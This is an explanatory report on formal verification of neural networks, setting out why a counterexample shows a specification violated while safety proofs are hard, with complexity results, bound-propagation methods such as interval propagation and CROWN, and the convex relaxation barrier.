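# Incomplete verifiers, and the asymmetry between certifying AI behavior safe and showing it unsafe

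## Safe, unsafe and unknown: what each tool can say and how it can be wrong

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried. It grew out of formal verification, the older practice of proving that hardware and software meet their designers' requirements. Testing involves running the system on particular inputs and examining the outputs. It includes benchmarks and red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke an AI system into unsafe behavior. Developers use both proof and testing to argue that a system is safe. However, a proof attempt can be inconclusive even when the system is safe, and testing can miss unsafe behavior.

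### The verification question

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the question in one line. Take a network f, a condition P that picks out the inputs of interest, and a condition Q that every safe output meets. A verifier then has to decide whether

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

or in words, whether every input in the set X that P picks out leads to an output in the safe set. The inputs and the safe outputs together form the *specification*. An input in X whose output falls outside the safe set is a *counterexample*.

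Consider a classifier that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. One image shows a 7, and the network labels it correctly. Let X contain every image that differs from this one by at most 0.012 in each pixel, a change a person would hardly notice, and let an output count as safe if 7 gets the highest score. This property is called local robustness. The figure of 0.012 comes from *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025), a thesis that compares eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each. A proof for one image covers only that image's neighborhood. Nobody has a formula for "all pictures of a 7", so specifications usually use small regions around known examples, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain.

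For a chatbot, let X contain every message of up to 100 tokens (word fragments), and let a reply count as safe if it gives no usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The question has the same form, but the inputs and the safety condition are harder to define. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so x has to include the random numbers as well as the message. No formula separates usable instructions from harmless chemistry, so a person or another model has to judge each reply.

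### One failure refutes, no list of successes proves

Both claims begin with "for every", so a single counterexample makes either one false, however many other inputs went well. Mathematicians take this for granted, but programmers often did not. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (July 1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained that when a program failed, the programmer would excuse it by saying the case was a very special one.

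Confirmation is another matter. Suppose a tester runs a thousand images from X and the classifier answers 7 every time. Brightness is a real number, so X contains infinitely many more. One can build a second classifier that gives the same answers on those thousand images and reads some other image in X as a 1. The test record would look identical for both classifiers, so the record cannot settle which of them the tester has. A longer list changes the thousand to a million and leaves the argument as it was. (What a long list can do, if the tester draws the inputs at random, is limit how *often* failures occur.)

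Image files store brightness in 256 steps, so the set of possible images is finite, but it is still too large to test exhaustively. A change of 0.012 of the brightness range is about three steps either way, so each pixel can take at least four values. Across 784 pixels, that makes at least 4⁷⁸⁴ images, more than 10⁴⁷⁰. There are also about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. When the set is small, testing every case is a valid proof, as the online essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out.

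That essay takes its title from the best-known statement of the contrast. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs and took tens of microseconds for each, so checking them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A chip that does a billion multiplications a second could now check them in about seven months, but checking 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs would still be infeasible.

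Dijkstra concluded from this that as long as an engineer treats a mechanism as a black box, sampling is the only option, and sampling can miss whole classes of critical cases. The alternative is to reason from the mechanism's internal structure. Verifiers do this with neural networks by using the weights, whereas an ordinary test needs only inputs and outputs.

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) applies the remark to adversarial attacks, programs that search for small input changes that fool a neural network. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that concluding a network is robust because an attack failed "confuses failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier".

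### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is *sound* if every "safe" verdict it returns is true of the mathematical model it analyzes. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every specification that is true. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives nearly the same definitions, as does König, who adds that a sound and complete tool will also establish when a property fails. A verifier can have either property without the other. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless, while one that always returned "safe" would be complete but unsound, because it would also approve false specifications.

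An *incomplete* verifier is sound but fails to prove some true specifications. It typically computes a region that provably contains every output the network can produce on X. If the whole region lies in the safe set, so do the real outputs. If part of the region lies outside the safe set, the tool returns "unknown", because that part may contain real outputs or may exist only because the approximation is loose. "Unknown" therefore does not mean "unsafe", and *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) notes that an input may have no adversarial example even when an incomplete tool fails to certify it.

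Testing also gives incomplete results, but *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) warns against confusing it with incomplete verification. Testing checks the system's exact behavior on a few inputs, while an incomplete verifier checks a simplified version of the system on all the inputs in X. A system can therefore pass its tests with most of X unexamined, whereas a "safe" verdict from the verifier covers all of X.

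People use incomplete verifiers mostly because complete ones take so much computing time. A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every question only if it has unlimited time. Under a time limit, it can return "unknown" too. In König's comparison, five complete verifiers that run on ordinary processors faced 2,500 robustness questions about ReLU networks, a common type, trained on small color photographs. With default settings, they settled 972 between them, and no question was settled by all five. Three verifiers that run on graphics processors did much better, with 2,364 questions settled by at least one of them and 1,048 by all three.

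By definition, soundness also covers only the model a verifier analyzes, which differs slightly from the program that runs because deployed networks round their arithmetic. Verifiers themselves have bugs too. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) and *SoundnessBench* (2024) test verifiers for false certificates, which real tools have issued.

### Five tools and their errors

A *falsifier* is any program, such as an adversarial attack, that searches for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. In the table, a *false certificate* is a "safe" verdict on a system that violates the specification, a *false alarm* is a reported violation that is not real, and a tool *misses* a violation if the violation exists but the tool finishes without reporting it.

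| Tool | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | "Unknown" or clean result | False certificate? | False alarm? | Missed violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete verifier | Every input in X gives a safe output | Not available from bounds alone; needs an added attack | No proof found; the system may be safe or unsafe | Not on the mathematical model; possible through bugs or rounding | No, unless a reader takes "unknown" for "unsafe" | Yes, as "unknown" |
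| Complete verifier | Every input in X gives a safe output | A counterexample exists | Time or memory ran out | Not on the mathematical model; possible through bugs or rounding | Rarely; a counterexample can vanish on the deployed system | Only when it runs out of time or memory |
| Falsifier | Never | This input breaks the specification | The search ended empty-handed | Issues none; a reader may treat a clean result as one | Rarely; rerunning the input settles it | Yes |
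| Red team | Never | Someone judged this output unsafe | These people, with this effort, found nothing | Issues none; a reader may treat a clean result as one | Yes, if the judgment is wrong | Yes |
| Fixed benchmark | Never, for inputs off the list | A listed input gave an output that the scorer marked unsafe | The system passed on the listed inputs | Issues none; a reader may treat a pass as one | Yes, if the scorer errs | Yes, anything off the list |

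Verifiers and falsifiers both miss violations. When a sound verifier misses one, it returns "unknown", so the user knows the question is still open. A falsifier reports no violation both when the system is safe and when the search was poor, and the user can't tell which from the result.

False alarms depend more on the specification than on the tool. For the digit classifier, anyone can feed the reported image back in and see whether 7 still scores highest. For the chatbot, two careful judges may disagree over whether a vague recipe counts as usable. A red team can therefore report an output that the chatbot did produce but that doesn't violate the specification, which hardly ever happens with images.

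### The same words with other meanings

Some of the literature reverses these terms. Two papers at the 2005 *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* used "sound" in opposite senses. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, traced the word to logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments, and called a bug detector sound if it finds every error of a given class. Godefroid, in *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, called a *bug* sound if it can really occur, which makes testing the sound method.

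In both uses of the word, a tool is sound if what it reports is true, but the uses differ in what the tool reports. A tool that reports that a program has no bugs must not have missed any, while a tool that reports bugs must report only real ones. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) follows the second use and counts a bug finder as sound when all its reports are valid.

The meaning of "complete" also varies. In *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) studied RacerD, a Facebook tool that looks for places where two threads of a program can clash over the same memory. Developers had fixed more than 2,500 such clashes after its reports, although it was known to miss some. They proved that an idealized version of RacerD, under certain assumptions, reports only real clashes. They remark that static-analysis researchers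 often call this property "complete", while in testing it is sometimes called "sound". The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies the static-analysis usage to neural networks: a sound method misses no violations, and a complete one raises no false alarms. By that definition an attack on an image classifier is complete, because every violation it finds is real. The usage also appears in recent formal work such as *Mizzle* (2026), which presents a logic for proving that bugs in concurrent programs really can occur.

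"False positive" is even more confusing. The online guide *Soundness and Completeness* uses it for a wrong "safe" verdict, while *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) uses it for a warning about an error that is not there. A "false negative" is a missed violation in the 2022 survey, but in Sidibomma's *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) it is a robust input that the verifier failed to certify. From here on, this report applies "sound" and "complete" only to verifiers, in the senses defined above, and uses "false certificate" and "false alarm" rather than referring to positives and negatives.

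### Where the evidence goes

Verdicts about single specifications can help someone decide whether to deploy a system. In many industries, that decision is based on a document called a *safety case*. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The evidence can come from analysis, tests, history or judgment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks for advanced AI.

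A safety case needs both proof and attack because each covers cases the other misses. A certificate for the digit classifier covers every input in one neighborhood of one image, but not a smudged 7 outside it. Red teams can test the smudged 7, or try to elicit the nerve-agent recipe, without a formal specification, but they can only try a sample of inputs. Feakins and colleagues object to arguments that a frontier AI system is safe because its developer could not find problems at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because the test planes didn't crash.

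Bishop argues in *Safety Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that trying and failing to falsify a claim can raise confidence in it, and notes that the UK's nuclear regulators want such attempts to come from people independent of the supplier. Independence matters because developers have a motive to search badly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer who tests a model's hacking skills on tasks unlikely to bring them out. Its remedy is a negative part of the safety case, a systematic search for *defeaters*, meaning any information that undermines a step of the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked example and leaves some of them open. An open defeater there is much like an "unknown" from a verifier, because it marks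 a place where the argument needs more evidence without showing that the case fails.

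## Theory: why a violation is easier to demonstrate than its absence

A single counterexample refutes a safety claim, while no list of successes proves it. This logical asymmetry does not determine how much work it takes to refute or prove a claim. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs, has fairly precise results on this for neural networks. They depend on distinguishing the work of finding an answer from the work of checking one that somebody else has found.

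### NP and coNP

3SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause holds, where each clause has three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to try. But anyone who has a setting that works can show it to others, who can check it in seconds.

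*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence, called a *witness*, that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the witness's length and the time needed to check it are polynomial, which means they grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

The opposite question is whether the formula has no working setting. A yes answer is a claim about all 2³⁰⁰ settings, and nobody knows how to prove it with short evidence for every such formula. This question belongs to *coNP*, the class of questions whose *no* answers have short witnesses.

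3SAT is also *NP-complete*, which means that every question in NP translates quickly into it. A fast method for 3SAT would therefore give a fast method for all of NP, and NP would equal P, the class of questions that computers can answer in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P differs from NP and that NP differs from coNP, but nobody has proved either.

### A violation has a short witness

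A ReLU network computes weighted sums and passes them through units that apply ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The violation question is whether some input in X leads to an unsafe output. For the digit classifier, this question splits into nine, one for each digit that might score at least as high as 7.

The obvious witness to a violation is the offending image, since anyone can run the network on it and compare the scores. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early complete verifier, used this argument to place the question of whether a violation exists in NP. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that the argument did not rule out a network whose only violations were impossible to write down, since inputs are real numbers and can have infinitely many digits.

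Their repair is to guess whether each ReLU unit is on (passing its sum through) or off (giving 0), instead of guessing the input. With that pattern fixed, the network is a linear function, and looking for a violation becomes a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that computers can solve in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with polynomially many digits. So a network with rational weights that has any violation also has one short enough to write down and check.

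Proving that a ReLU network has no violation can be hard because its units can form so many on/off patterns. Each pattern is an easy problem, and a network with 20 units has only about a million, so a computer can check them all. A network with 300 units has about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

### Finding one is hard too

To show that the violation question is NP-complete, one has to translate 3SAT into it. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not A" becomes 1 − a. The clause "A or B or C" becomes

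1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. With m clauses, the sum of these values reaches m only when every clause holds.

The trouble is that an input can also be 0.5. Katz and colleagues attached a small extra circuit to each input to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets every value between 0 and 1 through. They replaced it with

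ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Now call an output unsafe if the clauses add up to m and all these checks give 0. The network has a violation exactly when the formula has a working setting.

An attack that quickly found a violation in every ReLU network that has one would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. If an attack were guaranteed to find any existing violation within an hour, an hour without a result would prove the network safe. But unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time attack can have such a guarantee for all networks, which is why failed attacks prove so little. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard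 as every problem in NP.

### Some safe networks have no short proof

Safety is the "no" answer to the violation question, so deciding whether a network is safe is coNP-complete. If every safe network had a short proof of its safety, in any format that a computer can check quickly, the safety question would be in NP. Every coNP question can be translated into the safety question, so NP and coNP would then be the same class. If NP and coNP differ, then for any polynomial limit on proof length, some safe networks have no proof within the limit. These networks still have proofs, such as a check of all their on/off patterns, but those proofs may be far too long to produce or read.

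| | Finding it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | No fast method for every network, unless P = NP | One run of the network |
| Proof of safety | No fast method for every network, unless P = NP | Some safe networks have only very long proofs, unless NP = coNP |

The two rows differ only in the right-hand column. A red team that finds a violation can prove it to a skeptic just by sharing the input, while a developer whose network is safe may have no comparable evidence to share.

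A sound verifier that finishes in polynomial time on every question must return "unknown" for some safe networks, unless P equals NP. Better engineering can make those cases rarer but can't eliminate them.

### Simpler networks do not escape

These results do not seem to depend on large or contrived networks, since Sälzer and Lange showed that finding a violation stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output. Much of the work since then has tried other restrictions.

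*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a violation is still NP-complete, and proving safety coNP-complete, for networks with many layers but only four units in each and a single input between 0 and 1. The construction encodes the values of all the 3SAT variables as base-4 digits of that input, using 1 for true and 3 for false. The problem is easy with one unit per layer, and its difficulty is unknown with two or three.

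Limiting the number of inputs helps only if the number is very small. A network with a single hidden layer of n units divides a d-dimensional input space into at most about nᵈ regions and is linear on each. With 1,000 units and five inputs, there can be up to about 10¹⁵ regions. Froese and colleagues show that, assuming 3SAT needs exponential time, essentially no method beats checking the regions one by one in the worst case.

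An earlier result had suggested that verification becomes even harder when arithmetic is rounded, as it is on computers. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) attribute that result to its richer specification language. With ordinary linear specifications, deciding whether a rounded network has a violation is still NP-complete.

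*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, unless randomized algorithms can solve all of NP quickly, no sound and complete verifier can be fast for every starting network, even on average over random noise added to the weights. The noise is about 0.0005 per weight, where the weights lie between −1 and 1, so under the same assumption the difficulty does not depend on delicately tuned weights. The proof builds networks from formulas with m clauses that are either fully satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated under every assignment. The gap between the network's largest output in these two cases grows with m, fast enough that the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

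A network that steers a vehicle acts repeatedly, with each state leading to the next. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, model this by feeding the output of a network of width 4 back in as its input, and ask whether it ever reaches an unsafe state. If the number of steps is comparable to the size of the problem, the question is NP-complete. If the step limit is written in ordinary digits, so that a few more digits allow vastly more steps, the question is complete for NEXPTIME, the counterpart of NP in which witnesses and checking times may be exponential. With no limit on the steps, the question is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The asymmetry is greatest in this last case, because checking one step, then two, then three will eventually expose any violation, while no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe network.

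### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, process text of varying length. At each position, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other positions, with weights that depend on the text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that accept or reject a text, as a spam filter does, and ask whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. If accepting is the unsafe behavior, this is the same as asking whether a violation exists.

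If text length is unlimited and arithmetic is exact, no algorithm can decide for every transformer whether it accepts any text at all. The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which one must decide whether a given set of tiles can form a correct pattern of any size between a given first and last tile, under rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. No algorithm solves every such puzzle. For each puzzle, the proof constructs a transformer that accepts exactly those texts that spell out a correct tiling, so a complete verifier for transformers would solve every puzzle. Incomplete methods remain possible.

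Their proof needed "hardmax" attention, which looks only at the highest-scoring positions. It left open the case of softmax, the smoother weighting that chatbots use. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that the softmax case is also undecidable, for transformers with only two attention layers and no information about word order.

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable. With so few distinct values, a transformer of the kind Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange study can't distinguish some very long texts from shorter ones. They show that if its encoding of word positions repeats periodically and it accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length, so a search can stop there. The problem is in NEXPTIME for transformers with such periodic encodings. With arbitrary position encodings, it is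 at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P equals NP.

A violation can also exist whose witness is too long for anyone to enter as input. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) allow attention to pick out the most recent matching position, which lets a small transformer count to enormous numbers. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can have 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, although the transformer's size is only polynomial in n.

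Chatbots have a maximum input length. If that length is comparable to the size of the problem, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the violation question is NP-complete. A harmful prompt is then a short witness of a violation, and safety is again a claim about every possible prompt. The length limit must also cover the model's output. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers can carry out any computation if they can write unlimited intermediate steps, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such a model will ever write a given word.

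### Testing without access to the weights

All these results concern verifiers that can read the weights. A tester who can only submit inputs faces a simpler obstacle, which does not depend on any unproved assumption.

Let D be the set of possible inputs. The earlier argument about two digit classifiers with the same test record holds even when only one input in D is untried, because that input could be the bad one. A sound black-box verifier therefore has to try every input in D before it can answer "safe".

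For texts of up to n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, that means

V + V² + … + Vⁿ

queries, which is at least Vⁿ. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, give the same exponential bound and conclude that practical verification needs input sets with more structure than a length limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000, even five-token messages number about 3 × 10²³, and a billion queries a second would take about ten million years. Choosing the queries at random doesn't rescue the tester. If a single bad input is equally likely to be anywhere in D, then k different queries find it with probability k/|D|.

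Systems with one isolated bad input are easy to build. For example, a ReLU unit can count the positions at which an n-token message agrees with a secret message and subtract n − 1, which gives 1 for the secret message and 0 for every other message of that length. Someone who knows the secret can demonstrate the violation with a single query.

### Worst cases and ordinary networks

These results do not show that the networks people train in practice are hard to verify. The hardness proofs use networks constructed by hand from a formula or a tiling puzzle, and a worst-case result requires only that some networks be hard. Soltanalian states that the noise theorem does not claim that typical trained networks are usually hard. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists the task of relating such formal results to the behavior of trained models as a central challenge for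 the field.

Verifiers have often done better in practice than the theory suggests. *Reluplex* verified properties of networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and these networks were ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The verifiers that König ran on graphics processors also settled, together, most of the questions they were given. But those questions were about small image classifiers, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as still largely out of reach for formal verification. Their hardness proof needs transformers that can keep enormous counts, so they suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't, which might take less computation to verify.

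## Proofs by bounding the output, and where "unknown" comes from

The hardness results rule out a fast verifier that settles every question, but they allow one that proves many specifications and returns "unknown" for the rest. Most fast verifiers use *bound propagation*. They compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on the values in each layer, for all inputs in X at once, and carry these limits through to the output. For the digit classifier, they bound nine margins, each the score of 7 minus the score of another digit. If the lower limits on all nine are above 0, the classifier labels every image in X as 7.

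To compute such limits, a verifier replaces the network with a simplified version called a *relaxation*. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a relaxation may add fake activations (neuron outputs that no real input produces) but must not exclude a true one. The fake activations cause the "unknown" results.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method gives every neuron its own interval. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its center μ and its radius r. When a layer computes Wx + b, the new centers and radii are

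μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the next interval. In the digit classifier, each pixel starts with its own brightness as the center and 0.012 as the radius. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Each interval is correct by itself, but the method ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, yet subtracting their intervals gives a range from −2 to 2. Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem in the last layer by merging that layer with the specification, so that they bound the margin between two scores directly instead of bounding each score and subtracting.

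A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show the effect on a verdict. Let

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.25

for x between −1 and 1, and call an output safe if it is above 0. When x is negative or zero, both units give 0 and f(x) = 0.25. When x is positive, f(x) = 2x − x + 0.25 = x + 0.25. The lowest output is therefore 0.25, and the network is safe.

Interval bound propagation starts from −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, which puts 2x between −2 and 2. So ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1. The lowest output these intervals allow is 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75. No input reaches −0.75, because the first unit is 0 only when x ≤ 0 and the second is 1 only when x = 1. But the intervals don't capture this relationship between the units, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

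### Linear bounds and the triangle

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, CROWN, which bounds each neuron between two straight lines instead of two constants. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes another well-known verifier, DeepPoly, as mathematically identical to CROWN.

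The *pre-activation* z of a ReLU is the weighted sum that enters it. Suppose the verifier has already established that l ≤ z ≤ u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. In both cases its graph is a straight line over the whole range, so bounding it by lines adds no error. A unit with l < 0 < u is *unstable*, because it is on for some values of z and off for others. Its graph bends at 0, so no single line matches it over the whole range.

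For an unstable unit, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1 works as a lower bound. For negative z it lies at or below 0, and for positive z it lies at or below z. If a verifier keeps the upper line together with both extreme lower lines, 0 and z, the region between them is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the *triangle relaxation*, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of one ReLU. (A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.)

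CROWN keeps only one lower line per unit, which allows it to work by substitution:

1. It finds l and u for every unit, one layer at a time, using the steps below on the part of the network up to that unit.
2. It gives each unit one upper line and one lower line.
3. To get a lower bound on the output, it starts at the last layer. Wherever a unit has a positive weight it substitutes the lower line, and wherever the weight is negative it substitutes the upper line. The result is a linear function of the layer before.
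4. It repeats this, layer by layer, until the bound is a linear function of the input, w·x + c.
5. It takes the minimum over X. If each input can move by at most ε from its starting value in x₀, the minimum is w·x₀ + c − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), since the worst case pushes every input in its harmful direction.

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could bound the output of a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Because step 1 repeats the substitution for every layer, the computation grows with the square of the depth.

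In the example, both units are unstable. ReLU(2x) has a positive weight, so it needs a lower line, which is 2ax. ReLU(x) has a negative weight, so it needs an upper line, and with l = −1 and u = 1 that line is (x + 1)/2. Substituting them gives

f(x) ≥ 2ax − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25 = (2a − ½)x − 0.25.

The minimum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is −|2a − ½| − 0.25, which depends on the slope a. Verifiers like CROWN typically choose a slope of 0 or 1 for each unit, based on l and u. Here a slope of 0 gives −0.75, the same bound as intervals give, and a slope of 1 gives −1.75, which is worse. The best choice is a = ¼, which makes the two terms in x cancel and leaves −0.25.

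α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), searches for good slopes. It adjusts all the slopes in the network together by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound holds even if the search stops early, though it may be loose. In this network the search would end with a bound of −0.25, so the verdict would still be "unknown".

### The same verdict for an unsafe network

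If we replace 0.25 with −0.1, the network violates its specification, because at x = 0 both units give 0 and the output is −0.1. The calculations are the same as before, except that every bound is 0.35 lower.

| Method | Lower bound, constant 0.25 (safe) | Lower bound, constant −0.1 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.75 | −1.1 |
| Lines, slope 1 | −1.75 | −2.1 |
| Lines, slope 0 | −0.75 | −1.1 |
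| Lines, best slope (¼) | −0.25 | −0.6 |
| True minimum | 0.25 | −0.1 |

All the bounds are negative, so every method answers "unknown" for both networks. The size of a negative bound doesn't show which network is safe either, because intervals give the safe network −0.75, while the best lines give the unsafe one −0.6.

For a general constant c, the true minimum is c and the best linear bound is c − 0.5. The verifier proves safety when c is above 0.5 and answers "unknown" otherwise, although the network is unsafe only when c is 0 or less. The 0.5 gap comes entirely from the upper line, which at x = 0 allows ReLU(x) to be 0.5 when it is really 0.

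A failed proof suggests where to look for a violation. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, take the input that gives the relaxation its worst output and run the real network on it. With the triangle relaxation, that input is x = 0 for both versions of the example. The real outputs there are 0.25 and −0.1, so one run is enough to show that the unsafe network is unsafe. For the safe network, the run shows only that this input is not a violation. Proving that network safe takes further work, such as splitting the problem at x = 0.

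### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes can't improve on −0.25 in the example, and neither can the full triangle. The relaxed output is at least

max(0, 2x) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25,

which also has its minimum at x = 0, where it equals −0.25. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this is a general limit. They brought the fast linear methods of the time into one framework, in which each method relaxes every nonlinear unit separately. For ReLU networks, none of them can beat a linear program that uses the triangle for every unit. Some verifiers worked instead on the dual problem, a reformulation whose solutions also give valid lower bounds. Salman and colleagues proved that these methods face the same limit, which they called the *convex relaxation barrier*.

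The barrier would matter little if the triangle bounds were usually close to the truth. To test this, the researchers solved the linear programs exactly, including two for each hidden neuron to get the tightest l and u. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They then compared the largest change to an image that they could prove harmless with the smallest change by which an attack fooled the network. For handwritten digits and networks without certified training, the smallest successful attack was between 1.5 and 5 times as large as the largest change proved harmless. The exact solutions gave only slightly better results than a much faster approximation, so faster or more careful versions of the same approach could improve little on it.

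The true threshold lies somewhere in that gap, because attacks also miss some errors. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an 8 on which a standard attack, run for 200 steps and restarted ten times, found no error, while an exhaustive search found a version that the network classified as a 2.

An exact solver shows more accurately how many "unknown" verdicts concern safe inputs. Salman and colleagues ran one for up to an hour per problem on a small, normally trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. When each pixel could change by 0.02, the triangle relaxation proved 73.6% of the test images safe. For another 10.1%, the network was wrong from the start or an attack succeeded. The remaining 16.4% were undecided, and the exact solver proved at least 12.9 percentage points of that remainder safe. So about four in five of the undecided images were safe, but the relaxation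 had failed to prove it. That proportion applies to one network and one radius, so it doesn't justify reading "unknown" as "probably safe" elsewhere.

The barrier also depends on how a verifier sets l and u, because the triangle depends on them. A typical linear-programming verifier fixes them before it bounds the output. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) notes that α-CROWN can do better than such a verifier when it adjusts the bounds on earlier layers and on the output together.

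### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle fails in the example because it bounds the two units separately, even though ReLU(2x) is always twice ReLU(x). A *multi-neuron relaxation* puts one convex region around the joint values of several units. Here, the smallest such region contains only points where the first value is twice the second. The output is then at least ReLU(x) + 0.25, so the lower bound rises to 0.25, which is exact. Baader and colleagues proved more generally that any piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a single-layer network that multi-neuron relaxations bound exactly.

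With two inputs, relaxing each neuron separately gives loose bounds even on very simple functions. The larger of x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the whole expression is (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this gives 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues show that no finite ReLU network computes the maximum in a way that lets the triangle relaxation bound it exactly on every box of inputs.

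*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presented a way to get past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. It relaxes each neuron as a function of all the inputs that feed it, rather than relaxing the ReLU as a function of its single pre-activation. The resulting region is tighter than the triangle, and a fast propagation method based on it outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

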